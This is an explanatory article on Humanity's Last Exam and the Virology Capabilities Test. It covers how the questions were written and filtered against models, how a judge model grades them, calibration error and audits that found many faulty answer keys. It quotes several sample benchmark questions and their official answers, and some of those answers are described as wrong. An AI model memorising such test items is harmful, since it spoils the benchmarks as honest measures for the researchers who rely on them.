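# Humanity's Last Exam and the Virology Capabilities Test: what two expert-written AI tests of 2025 measure and what they changed

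## What are these two tests, and who made them?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are two sets of very hard questions that human specialists wrote to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both came out in the first four months of 2025. HLE covers academic knowledge broadly, with 2,500 public questions on subjects from Biblical Hebrew to hummingbird anatomy. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, built it with Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. VCT is narrower, with 322 questions that describe problems in virology experiments and ask what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built VCT, also with the Center for AI Safety.

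The first results seemed to conflict, partly because the tests' makers chose their questions differently. In January 2025 Scale AI announced that current models answered fewer than 10% of HLE's questions correctly. In April OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% on VCT, about double the 22.1% that virologists averaged on questions from their own specialties, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. HLE's organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed it, so low scores at launch were partly guaranteed. SecureBio filtered by human performance instead, removing questions that non-experts could answer with a web search.

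### Benchmarks, and how they wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to test AI models. A computer can usually mark the answers, and each model gets a single score that anyone can compare with last year's scores or a competitor's.

HLE's direct predecessor is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a test of undergraduate-level knowledge in subjects such as US history. Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, led the work on it. AI systems gave almost random answers when the MMLU paper came out in 2021, Hendrycks told Reuters in *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful tech* (2024). Anthropic's Claude models then reached about 77% in 2023 and nearly 89% a year later. The best models have since passed 90%, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors reported in *A benchmark of expert-level academic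 questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper.

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. If two models score 91% and 92%, and a few of the remaining questions have mistakes in the answer key, the one-point gap is close to meaningless. A third model that is far better than either would have almost no room to score higher.

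Models have been saturating tests quickly. Hendrycks also released MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, in 2021. The best model then scored under 10%, and models passed 90% three years later. In its AI Index for 2025, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) counted MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming) as saturated, and listed HLE among the harder tests that researchers had turned to in response. Leading models then gained 30 percentage points on HLE in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

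Contamination can also make a benchmark unreliable. This happens when the questions or answers end up in a model's training data or search results, so that the model can repeat an answer without working it out. HLE's organisers kept some questions private for this reason. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably been exposed to the public ones before.

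### Three terms from the safety side

Everything so far applies to any benchmark, but VCT is also part of how AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities. That more specialised practice has some terms of its own.

Knowledge is *dual-use* when it is useful both for beneficial work and for causing harm. Virology is a standard example, since the laboratory skills that go into vaccines and antivirals could also help someone misuse a virus. SecureBio focused VCT on methods with dual-use potential and others closely related to them, but left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. It also cautions that VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se", because all the techniques in it are standard ones that researchers use daily for good ends. A few months before VCT, the Center for AI Safety, which helped make both tests, had excluded virology from HLE. Its call for contributions,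 *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, told contributors not to send questions related to virology, cyberweapons, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Benchmarks make up much of the biology sections in these reports. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that they accounted for around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and named VCT as one of the three most common benchmarks.

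A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. A policy might require the company to add filters or restrict access before releasing a model that could give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. Testing that ability directly would mean letting a novice try to make such a weapon with the model's help, so companies use test scores as part of the evidence. People disagree about where to set the thresholds. In AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott complained that some companies' thresholds were becoming so high that a real virologist, who plainly has the skills to do serious harm, would fall below them.

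### The three makers and their reasons

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022. The Center does research, supports other researchers in the field and advocates for safety standards. It is probably best known for a one-sentence public statement of May 2023 on the risk of human extinction from AI, which hundreds of professors and company leaders signed. In its call for HLE questions, the Center loosely described MMLU as its own work, but MMLU is older than the Center and is connected to it through Hendrycks.

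The Center said it made HLE to track AI progress. It argued that existing tests had become too easy for people to follow AI development well or tell how far the systems were from expert level. Its reason for VCT was more specific and concerned misuse. Hendrycks and Hiscott treat the score as a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability, which would help someone with bad intentions as much as a legitimate researcher, and they argue that developers should restrict who can get such help.

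Scale AI was founded in 2016. It built its business on supplying data and human evaluations for training leading AI models, and has recently expanded into AI applications for companies and governments, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). Its ties to AI developers grew closer after HLE's release. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, agreed to invest $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale, and that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta. Wang is one of the organisers listed on the HLE paper.

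Scale AI published its own version of the call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024), and most of its text is identical to the Center's. The stated reasons differ a little. The Center wrote that humanity must maintain a good understanding of what AI systems can do, while Scale wrote about distinguishing systems that ace undergraduate exams from those that can contribute to frontier research. At the release in January 2025, Summer Yue, Scale's director of research, added that HLE "provides a roadmap for future research and development". A roadmap is useful mainly to people building models, but this is one line in a press release and shouldn't be given much weight.

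SecureBio's main concern is biology, with AI second. The organisation argues, in a mission statement that appears in Founders Pledge's *SecureBio*, that advances in biotechnology will quickly increase the number of people able to create and release dangerous pathogens. Help from an AI model could also increase that number. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested textbook facts, but SecureBio objected that laboratory work often fails for other reasons, because a researcher has to interpret an ambiguous result, often from an image, and decide what to do next. The know-how for this, usually called tacit knowledge, passes between colleagues in lab meetings and hallway conversations and is seldom written down. VCT was SecureBio's attempt to measure how much of it a model can supply.

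Seth Donoughe, one of the SecureBio researchers behind VCT, told TIME that people have tried to make biological weapons before, and that a major reason they failed was lack of access to the right expertise (Chow, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*). If he is right, a model that supplies this expertise removes one of the obstacles. However, *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe's 2026 review of the previous year, describes how benchmark performance translates into changes in real-world risk as an open question.

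### From the call for questions to *Nature*

- **16 September 2024.** The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI ask experts everywhere for their hardest questions. Scale puts up $500,000 in prizes, and authors of accepted questions can become co-authors of the paper.
- **23 January 2025.** HLE comes out with 3,000 questions. The organisers then pay members of the public to find errors, in a programme that runs until 21 March, and the public set later settles at 2,500.
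- **April 2025.** SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety publish VCT in the week of 22 April. The major AI companies had received the results months before.
- **28 January 2026.** *Nature* publishes the HLE paper online.

The organisers' claims for HLE became more modest. In the first version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) called the test "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", where closed-ended means that each question has one definite answer that can be checked. In *Nature* they call it "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark" and use the initials in place of the full name. They also write there that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own, or that anyone has built artificial general intelligence.

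### Did Elon Musk prompt the exam?

One story credits Elon Musk with inspiring HLE. It comes from a New York Times column published the week HLE was released, *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025). In the full reprint, DT Next's *Eliza alert*, Hendrycks says a conversation with Musk inspired him to create harder tests. Hendrycks recalled that Musk had looked at MMLU and said, "These are undergrad level. I want things that a world-class expert could ..."

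Hendrycks told the story himself, and he is the only source for it. The column gives no date for the conversation and no comment from Musk. Reuters had interviewed Hendrycks about the same project four months earlier and noted that he advised Musk's company xAI, but did not mention the remark. The reason given then was that OpenAI's new model o1 had, in Hendrycks's words, "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks". Both versions of the call for questions give the same reason.

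The two accounts are compatible, since Musk's complaint describes the saturation problem more bluntly. His remark most likely pushed Hendrycks towards something that the state of MMLU already called for. But the push came from the owner of an AI company, and Hendrycks was then an adviser to both xAI and Scale AI.

### The two tests side by side

| | Humanity's Last Exam | Virology Capabilities Test |
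|---|---|---|
| Subject | Academic knowledge in over a hundred subjects; 41% of questions are mathematics | Troubleshooting of virology experiments |
| Size | 2,500 public questions, plus a private held-out set | 322 questions, 221 of them with an image |
| Authors | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, with questions from nearly 1,000 contributors | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, with researchers from MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC; 68 virologists contributed by SecureBio's count, 57 by Hendrycks and Hiscott's |
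| Access | Public | Restricted; SecureBio licenses evaluations to AI developers |
| Stated purpose | A common reference point on AI capabilities for scientists and policymakers | Measuring how well an AI model can assist with practical virology |

### Assessing risk, or keeping score?

Both tests come at least partly from people who worry about what AI might do. It is still unclear whether such tests extend benchmarking into risk assessment or mainly give AI companies something to compete on. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) raises the second possibility about HLE under the heading "Developers like leaderboards". Answering the question requires defining both possibilities so that evidence could count for or against each.

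Risk assessment here means estimating how likely a model is to enable serious harm, and how bad that harm would be, early enough to act on the estimate. For biological weapons, Hendrycks and Hiscott break the risk into the number of people with access to the skills, their intent, and the severity of what they could do. A question set bears mostly on access to skills, and only indirectly, because a model may answer correctly and still not help a person succeed in the lab. Uplift is the difference a model makes to people's performance compared with other resources, such as the internet.

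VCT was one of several inputs when SecureBio examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release in April 2026. The model scored 52.0% on VCT, better than every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio also gave it multi-step tasks to carry out with software tools, and three biologists with PhDs spent about 22 hours in conversation with it to examine its knowledge and what it would refuse to help with. The case for calling VCT's use risk assessment would be stronger with evidence that models with high scores give people uplift, or that scores have changed what a company did, such as adding a safeguard or holding back a release. The label is too generous if scores rise but no decision ever depends on them.

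Capability racing means competition among AI developers that speeds up the building of more powerful models. A company that includes its HLE score in a launch announcement is competing, but that alone does not show that development sped up. Better evidence would be that a developer trained models to do well on HLE-style questions, moved money or people because of a rival's score, or released something sooner than it would have without the tests. The last is hard to establish, because these companies had plenty of reasons to race before either test existed.

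## How was Humanity's Last Exam built and graded?

The organisers determined much of what an HLE score can mean by choosing which questions to include. An author wrote a question following a set of rules and tested it on several leading models. If the models failed, reviewers with graduate degrees scored the question and suggested changes. A smaller group of reviewers then picked the best of the remaining questions, and the organisers gave the final approval.

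### What a question had to look like

Every HLE question has a short answer that a computer can check. 76% of the questions are exact-match, which means the model has to produce an answer, such as a number or a name, that matches the answer key. The other 24% are multiple choice, with at least five options. About 14% of all questions include an image.

Besides the banned weapons topics and virology, the rules also excluded open-ended or subjective questions, such as requests for a proof or an explanation. Questions had to be original and could draw on unpublished research, but a quick web search was not supposed to turn up the answer. Each author also had to supply a detailed solution, their name and their institution.

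The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI wanted questions from people with at least some doctoral training or five years in a technical job. They had found that undergraduates tended to write questions that were too easy. Their rule of thumb for question writers was that a question was probably too easy if a randomly selected undergraduate could even understand it.

The published sample questions vary a lot in what they require. One asks for a number that hardly anyone knows, which is how many paired tendons a small paired bone in hummingbirds supports. The bone is embedded in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. Another sample reproduces an inscription from a Roman tombstone and asks for a translation of the Palmyrene script, the script of the ancient Syrian city of Palmyra.

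A third sample, from computer science, is multiple choice and relies much less on obscure knowledge. It describes a random process on a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The process sits on one line at a time, with the two ends labelled 0 and 1, and each step moves one end to a random neighbour of the other end. The task is to pick the family of graphs on which this process always settles into visiting all its possible states equally often. In some graphs, the points split into two groups, with lines running only between the groups. The end labelled 0 can never leave its starting group in such a graph, so the process can never reach half of its states. This rules out three of the five options.

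A model can gain points on HLE by recalling a very rare fact or by reasoning correctly through a few steps, and the overall score doesn't separate the two.

### Who wrote the questions, and for what reward

Scale AI's $500,000 prize fund offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Scale AI's employees and contractors could not win prizes. Co-authors with more accepted questions would appear higher in the paper's author list. The nearly 1,000 contributors came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

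The organisers awarded prizes for quality and novelty, but a question was eligible only if the models had first failed to answer it correctly. This gave question writers a reason to look for weak spots in those particular models and to keep adjusting a question until the models got it wrong. Phan and colleagues also advised writers to change a question, for instance by adding more answer options, when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

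Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, followed by biology and medicine (11%), computer science and AI (10%), physics (9%), the humanities and social sciences (9%), a mixed category of everything else (9%), chemistry (7%) and engineering (4%). Individual subjects include chess, poetry and classical ballet. The headline score counts every question equally, so a model that improves by ten percentage points in mathematics alone gains about four points overall, while the same improvement in engineering adds less than half a point.

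### The model filter

The submission system automatically ran each question through a panel of models. Questions with an image went to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview, two OpenAI models that could not process images. An exact-match question could go forward only if every model on its panel got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly.

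The exception for multiple choice allows for lucky guesses. Suppose that six models each guess at random among five options. The chance that all six miss is $0.8^6$, or about 26%, so a rule requiring every model to miss would reject roughly three quarters of the questions that the models can only guess at. A rule that allows one correct answer would keep about 66% of them.

Phan and colleagues also describe the multiple-choice rule slightly differently, as requiring the models to do worse on average than random guessing. The two versions are equivalent for six models and five options, since one correct answer in six is below the 20% expected from guessing, but they differ for the four-model panel, where one correct answer in four is 25%. The difference affects only a small part of the exam.

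The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. The paper counts attempts rather than distinct questions, and an author who reworked the same question five times presumably logged five, so these figures don't show that the models could answer four fifths of the experts' questions. Scale AI blurred the distinction at launch by describing the 70,000 as "trial questions".

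### Two rounds of human review

A question that models get wrong can still be a bad question, so the organisers had people check the 13,000 that remained. They recruited reviewers through Scale AI's Outlier platform. Each reviewer had a graduate degree and chose submissions from their own field.

In the first round of review, one to three reviewers scored each question from 0 (discard) to 5 ("top-notch") and sent comments to its author, who could then revise it. Under the reviewers' instructions, most questions should be at graduate level or above, but a few could be about films, television or riddles if they were hard. Reviewers gave a zero to any question about what is ethical or unethical.

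Reviewers also had to look for questions that models had failed for reasons other than difficulty. Models often answered correctly once formulas were formatted properly or text in an image was typed out, so the instructions required both fixes. Reviewers had to discard questions where the automatic marking had rejected a model's correct answer. They did not have to verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check, which affected how many wrong answers got through.

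The first round left about 6,000 candidate questions. For the second, the organisers chose the most thorough first-round reviewers and trained them to pick out the best questions, using a new scale from 0 to 6 and the earlier comments. The scale had a separate low mark for artificial difficulty, such as a long calculation that anyone could do with a calculator or some code. The models on the panel had no such tools, so a wrong answer to such a question would have shown only that they lacked them. The organisers then chose the final public and private questions.

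### From 3,000 questions to 2,500

The exam had 3,000 public questions at release, then 2,700, and finally 2,500. Scale AI explained the first cut only loosely. In February it announced an "improved beta" of the exam, together with the paid search for errors, and wrote that HLE "is being cleaned". The cut to 2,700 seems to have been part of this cleaning. *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, an archived page from Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, describes the 2,700-question version.

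The second cut is better documented. On 3 April 2025 Scale AI announced the final 2,500 questions and gave two reasons for the removals. One was that the public had reported errors in them. The reporting programme covered only major errors, such as a wrong answer or a flawed question. The organisers checked every report and consulted the question's author where appropriate. They replaced some of the deleted questions from a backup pool, so they must have removed more than 200.

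The other reason was that some answers were too easy to find online. The organisers marked a question as potentially searchable if a model answered it correctly with web search and incorrectly without it. A person then checked each marked question and removed it if a web search easily turned up the answer. Leading models scored about the same before and after the removals.

This procedure depended on the search models of early 2025, versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar. A question stayed in if those models could not find its answer, even if a more persistent search would have found it. "Unsearchable" therefore means that the answer was hard to look up at the time.

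### The private questions

The organisers kept some accepted questions private from the start. A model trained on the public questions should score noticeably higher on them than on private questions of similar difficulty. People whose questions were kept private could still receive a prize and co-authorship.

Researchers still wanted to contribute after the release, so the organisers reopened the platform and built a second private set. They received thousands more submissions and reviewed each by hand. They describe the new questions as similar to the originals in difficulty and quality.

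Scale AI's leaderboard reports scores only on the public questions, so readers cannot compare them with scores on the private ones. Since releasing the exam, the organisers have developed HLE-Rolling, a separate version that they keep correcting and updating. In the version of 17 September 2026, they replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from the private set, which can no longer serve as a hidden check now that they are in a released dataset. The swap also makes HLE-Rolling harder, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores on the original 2,500 questions.

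### How another model marks the answers

The organisers ask each model for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence figure from 0% to 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then judges the response. It receives the question, the response and the answer key, extracts the final answer, and decides whether it matches the key. The organisers instruct it not to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. The judge doesn't need to know the subject because it only compares two answers, but if the key is wrong, it will mark a correct response as wrong.

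The comparison is not always this simple. In one example that Phan and colleagues published, the answer key has

$$\frac{\cos(\pi/n)}{2\,(1+\cos(\pi/n))}$$

while the model being tested wrote

$$\frac{\cot(\pi/n)}{2\cot(\pi/2n)}.$$

These expressions look different but are equal (for $n=3$, both come to 1/6). The judge worked through the trigonometry and accepted the answer. A program comparing the text character by character would have rejected it. The judge also accepts numerical answers within a small margin of error.

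Scale AI notes that using a different judge or different instructions can change the result in borderline cases, such as how much rounding to accept, and encourages anyone reporting an HLE score to document which judge and instructions they used. The organisers used GPT-4o to mark answers when authors submitted their questions, and o3-mini to mark answers on the finished exam.

Even with perfect marking, a score on 2,500 questions has some statistical uncertainty. For a model that gets about half of them right, the 95% margin is roughly two percentage points either way. Scale AI accounts for this by setting a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose range of uncertainty lies entirely above its own. On the leaderboard for the 2,700-question version, this put four models with scores from 7.22% to 9.15% in joint second place.

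### Calibration error

HLE also uses the confidence figures to measure calibration error, the gap between a model's reported confidence and its actual accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. HLE uses the root mean square (RMS) version of the measure, with code from an earlier paper that Hendrycks co-wrote.

To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence. In the standard form,

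$$\text{RMS calibration error}=\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(a_b-c_b)^2}$$

where $N$ is the total number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, $a_b$ is the share of that group that is correct, and $c_b$ is the group's average stated confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them it reports 90% confidence and gets 5 right, so its accuracy is 10% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.8. On the other 50 it reports 60% confidence and gets 10 right, so its accuracy is 20% and the gap is 0.4. The squared gaps are 0.64 and 0.16. Each group holds half of the answers, so the weighted average is 0.40. The square root of that is about 0.63, so the model's calibration error is about 63%. This is slightly more than the plain average of the two gaps, 60%, because squaring gives extra weight to the larger one.

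A model can have low accuracy and still be perfectly calibrated. The imaginary model, which got 15 out of 100 questions right, would have had a calibration error of zero if it had reported 15% confidence every time. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, so GPT-4o must have reported very high confidence on nearly every question it got wrong.

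### What the model filter does to the scores

A hypothetical example shows how far the filter can lower the scores of the models on the panel. Experts write 1,000 draft questions. Model A reliably answers 650 of them correctly and reliably fails 250. On the remaining 100, its answers vary between runs and are right half the time. Its accuracy on the drafts is therefore 70%.

The organisers now run model A once and accept only the questions it fails. That leaves the 250 it always fails and about 50 of the 100 uncertain ones. When they test model A again on these 300 questions, it gets about 25 of the 50 uncertain ones right. Its score has dropped from 70% to about 8%, although the model hasn't changed.

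Model B answers as many of the drafts correctly as model A, but the organisers did not use it in the filter. Suppose it can answer 90 of the 300 questions, because it fails on somewhat different ones from model A, and that specialists, each working in their own field, would answer 90% of either set.

| | All 1,000 drafts | The 300 accepted questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (used in the filter) | 70% | 8% |
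| Model B (not used in the filter) | 70% | 30% |
| Specialists | 90% | 90% |

Model A is 20 points behind the specialists on the drafts but 82 points behind on the exam. Model B appears to be almost four times as good as model A, even though the two are equally able. The selection causes both distortions. The true gap between the models and the experts on HLE is unknown because the paper gives no score for human experts.

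The organisers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design", because the collection process tries to remove questions that existing models can answer. They attribute the few correct answers to randomness between runs, as in the example, and kept such questions rather than testing until the models scored zero. They also warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". In the abstract, they present the low scores as evidence of a marked gap between models and human experts, but they should have added that the scores are low partly because of how they selected the questions.

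The launch results are mixed evidence on how much the filter mattered. On text-only questions, o1, which was on the panel, scored 7.8%, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not, scored 13.4% at its high reasoning setting. One would expect that gap if the filter had lowered o1's score. But o3-mini's lead was largest in mathematics, where it scored 18.6% against o1's 7.4%, and it did worse than o1 in the humanities, so it may just have been better at mathematics. Grok 2, from Musk's company xAI, was also outside the panel, but it scored only 3.2%, lower than the panel models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

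Claude 4 Sonnet's score of only 7.8% is probably the best evidence that the questions were hard in their own right, because Anthropic released the model after HLE was public and it played no part in the filter. The filter explains why the panel's models started so close to zero, but other models of the period couldn't answer many of the questions either. VCT used a different filter, which avoids this distortion.

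The filter also affects calibration error. A model that reports 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right is perfectly calibrated. If the organisers then keep only the 200 questions it got wrong, the model is 80% confident on that set but never right, so its calibration error is 80%. The launch figures therefore probably overstate how overconfident the panel's models were in general. The overconfidence was still partly real, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, another model released after the exam, had a calibration error of 72%.

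### What changed for *Nature*

The *Nature* version omits the preprint's word "final" and uses initials for the exam's name. The organisers also removed the sentence "HLE may be the last academic exam we need to give to models" and their prediction that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Instead, they wrote that HLE should hasten the move to more dynamic and open-ended benchmarks, and acknowledged that mathematics and the sciences weigh heavily in the score.

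The organisers list models released after HLE separately, because their developers had access to the public questions. They also found that accuracy rose steadily as models generated more reasoning text before answering, up to about 16,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and then fell.

One contributor, writing in *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature*, was surprised to find the paper in the journal, and under a "more generic" title. The core teams had not kept all of their hundreds of co-authors informed. The October 2026 version of the preprint still has the original title and describes HLE as designed to be the "final" benchmark of its kind. It is therefore more likely that the journal's editors or reviewers wanted the milder wording than that the organisers had changed their minds.

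## What does a score on Humanity's Last Exam tell you?

A score on HLE depends on the answer key as well as on the model. Estimates of the share of questions with a wrong answer or another fault range from about 15%, by the organisers' own count, to more than 40% in physics.

### Checking the key against published research

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited HLE's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. Its search agent, Crow, and some independent specialists compared the official answers with published papers. The papers directly contradicted the official answer to 29% of the questions (±3.7 percentage points). According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), they supported around half of the answers. The verdict on the remaining fifth depended on how one read the question.

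One question on the exam is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, element 118. Physicists first made it that year, a few atoms at most, and each atom lasted about a millisecond, so the Earth contained none for practically all of 2002. Chemists also expect it to be a solid at room temperature and fairly reactive, which makes both "noble" and "gas" doubtful. In a thread titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a commenter called Metacelsus quoted this question and complained that the writers had chosen "gotchas" over deep questions.

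The model filter probably let in many of the errors, since a question with a wrong official answer passes it automatically. Writers could win prizes for getting questions past the filter, and a wrong answer could go unchecked because of the five-minute rule for reviewers.

Even careful writers would end up with a lot of errors under this system. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and give wrong answers to 50 of them, or 5%. The models solve 70% of the 950 sound questions, so 285 of those pass the filter. All 50 faulty questions pass too, assuming no model happens to give the same wrong answer. The accepted set then has 335 questions, and about 15% of them are faulty.

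FutureHouse has an interest in this finding, since an audit in which its own agent catches experts' mistakes is good publicity for the agent. An answer that contradicts the literature is also not necessarily wrong, because HLE allowed questions based on unpublished research, and a recent laboratory result may be right where older papers are wrong. But FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported.

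### The organisers' own count

Phan and colleagues estimate the expert disagreement rate for the public questions at 15.4%. Before the release, they ran two rounds of checks, each on a sample of 200 questions. Reviewers from leading American research universities checked the questions, and the question writers could rebut any objection. The organisers used the first round to find kinds of question that often had problems, such as those relying on rounded numbers or those from writers with low acceptance rates. They removed or revised similar questions, then drew a new sample, which gave the 15.4% figure. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five points either way.

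After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%, well below FutureHouse's 29%. But they used different rules, with several reviewers per question and a chance for the author to reply. If a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, their rate rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty.

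The organisers have a good argument for using several reviewers, since one reviewer sometimes knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

Their other two arguments are weaker. The first is that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments, so outsiders have trouble checking them. The contributor may well be right, but if independent specialists can't confirm an answer, it isn't clear what a model has failed at when it gives a different one. The second is that some multiple-choice questions have no perfect answer and ask for the most plausible option, and that reviewers needed to be told this, but the standard instructions to the models don't mention it.

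### Repairing the exam

The most thorough attempt to fix HLE comes from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) went through all 2,500 questions in two stages.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged whether each question was well posed and its answer correct. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and a question that strong models kept failing could be reviewed again. Internal experts made the decision on each question. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, AI models suggested more, and an expert chose or combined the best. Each repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test.

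The team approved 668 questions unchanged (27%), revised 1,143 (46%) and left 689 as uncertain (28%). More than 27% of HLE is right, because many of the revisions changed only the written solution, which has no effect on scores. The uncertain group is also large partly because the team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought experts could settle the matter.

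The results suggest that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a scoring problem. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%, on the text-only questions where the team had changed the wording or the official answer. On all text-only questions it rose 10 points, from 33.4% to 43.3%. If accuracy on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 10/38 of the total, or 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

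Some of the repairs are plainly right, such as the one to a mathematics question whose official formula failed when the reviewers worked out small cases by hand. Others are debatable, such as the change to a computer science question about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the second model accepts a word if the two models are identical. The official answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has watched the method run might prefer the original.

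The use of AI models in the repairs is a bigger worry. If the models' answers influenced the experts' choice of a new key, scores would rise even if the new key was no better. The team treated model answers as supporting evidence only. Alibaba's own model gained 8.2 points, no more than competing models did, so there's no sign that the company favoured its own model.

The repairs left the ranking of the seven models unchanged but narrowed some gaps. Qwen3-Max's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 5.1 points on the original questions to 1.8 on the repaired ones. The repairs also lowered calibration error for every model, including GPT-5.2, whose error fell from 45% to 36%. Some apparent overconfidence had come from models confidently giving correct answers that a faulty answer key marked wrong.

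### The physics questions

Errors seem to be more common in the physics questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit by faculty and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale. The audit covered the 98 of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. For each one, a physicist from the relevant subfield decided what had gone wrong. In 86 cases the question or the official answer was flawed. In 4 the automatic marking had rejected a correct response, and in only 8 the model had made a mistake on a sound question.

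After the team removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. A rise of roughly this size was inevitable, because the model had always failed the removed questions. The important finding is that at least 43% of the physics questions were faulty by the experts' standard. The true figure could be higher, since nobody checked the questions that the model got right.

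The physicists applied a strict standard, counting a question as faulty if it left out an assumption that a reader needed and could not infer. They could also see the model's responses, and some of them might have accepted a fluent but wrong derivation. But even if they misjudged a third of the 86 questions they counted as faulty, 28% of the physics questions would still be faulty.

| Who checked | Which questions | Share found faulty |
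|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Sample of 200 public questions | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All text-only questions | About 26%, calculated from the score changes |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202 in physics | At least 43% |

The organisers' figure is the lowest in the table, and the outside audits' figures are closer to one another than to it. The true rate for the whole exam is probably between 15% and 30%.

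### HLE-Rolling and other replacements

The organisers' long-term remedy is HLE-Rolling, which they announced alongside their reply to FutureHouse. It is meant to correct errors, add new questions and give researchers a test to use once models reach the limit of the original exam. About 70 people have contributed to it.

Correcting errors makes an exam easier for a good model, while swaps like the one in September 2026 make it harder, so a change in a model's score between versions could come from either.

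Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, combines several benchmarks into a widely quoted index. By late October 2026, the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed a set called HLE-Diamond as part of the index and the original HLE among its "legacy" evaluations. There are now at least five versions of the exam, counting Bio/Chem Gold and HLE-Verified, and scores on one can't be compared with scores on another.

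### How wrong keys affect a score

Suppose 15% of the official answers are wrong, and a model can solve 80% of the sound questions. It gets no credit on the faulty ones, because its answers there don't match the key. Its score is

$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68,$$

so the model appears to be at 68%, 12 points below its real ability on well-posed questions. More generally,

$$s = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

where $s$ is the score, $e$ is the share of faulty questions, $a$ is the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and $m$ is how often its answer matches a faulty key.

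A perfect model has $a=1$. If 15% of the answer keys are faulty and the model never matches one of them, it scores 85%, which is the ceiling. Lucky guesses on the faulty questions raise this ceiling by less than one percentage point, because only about a quarter of the questions are multiple choice.

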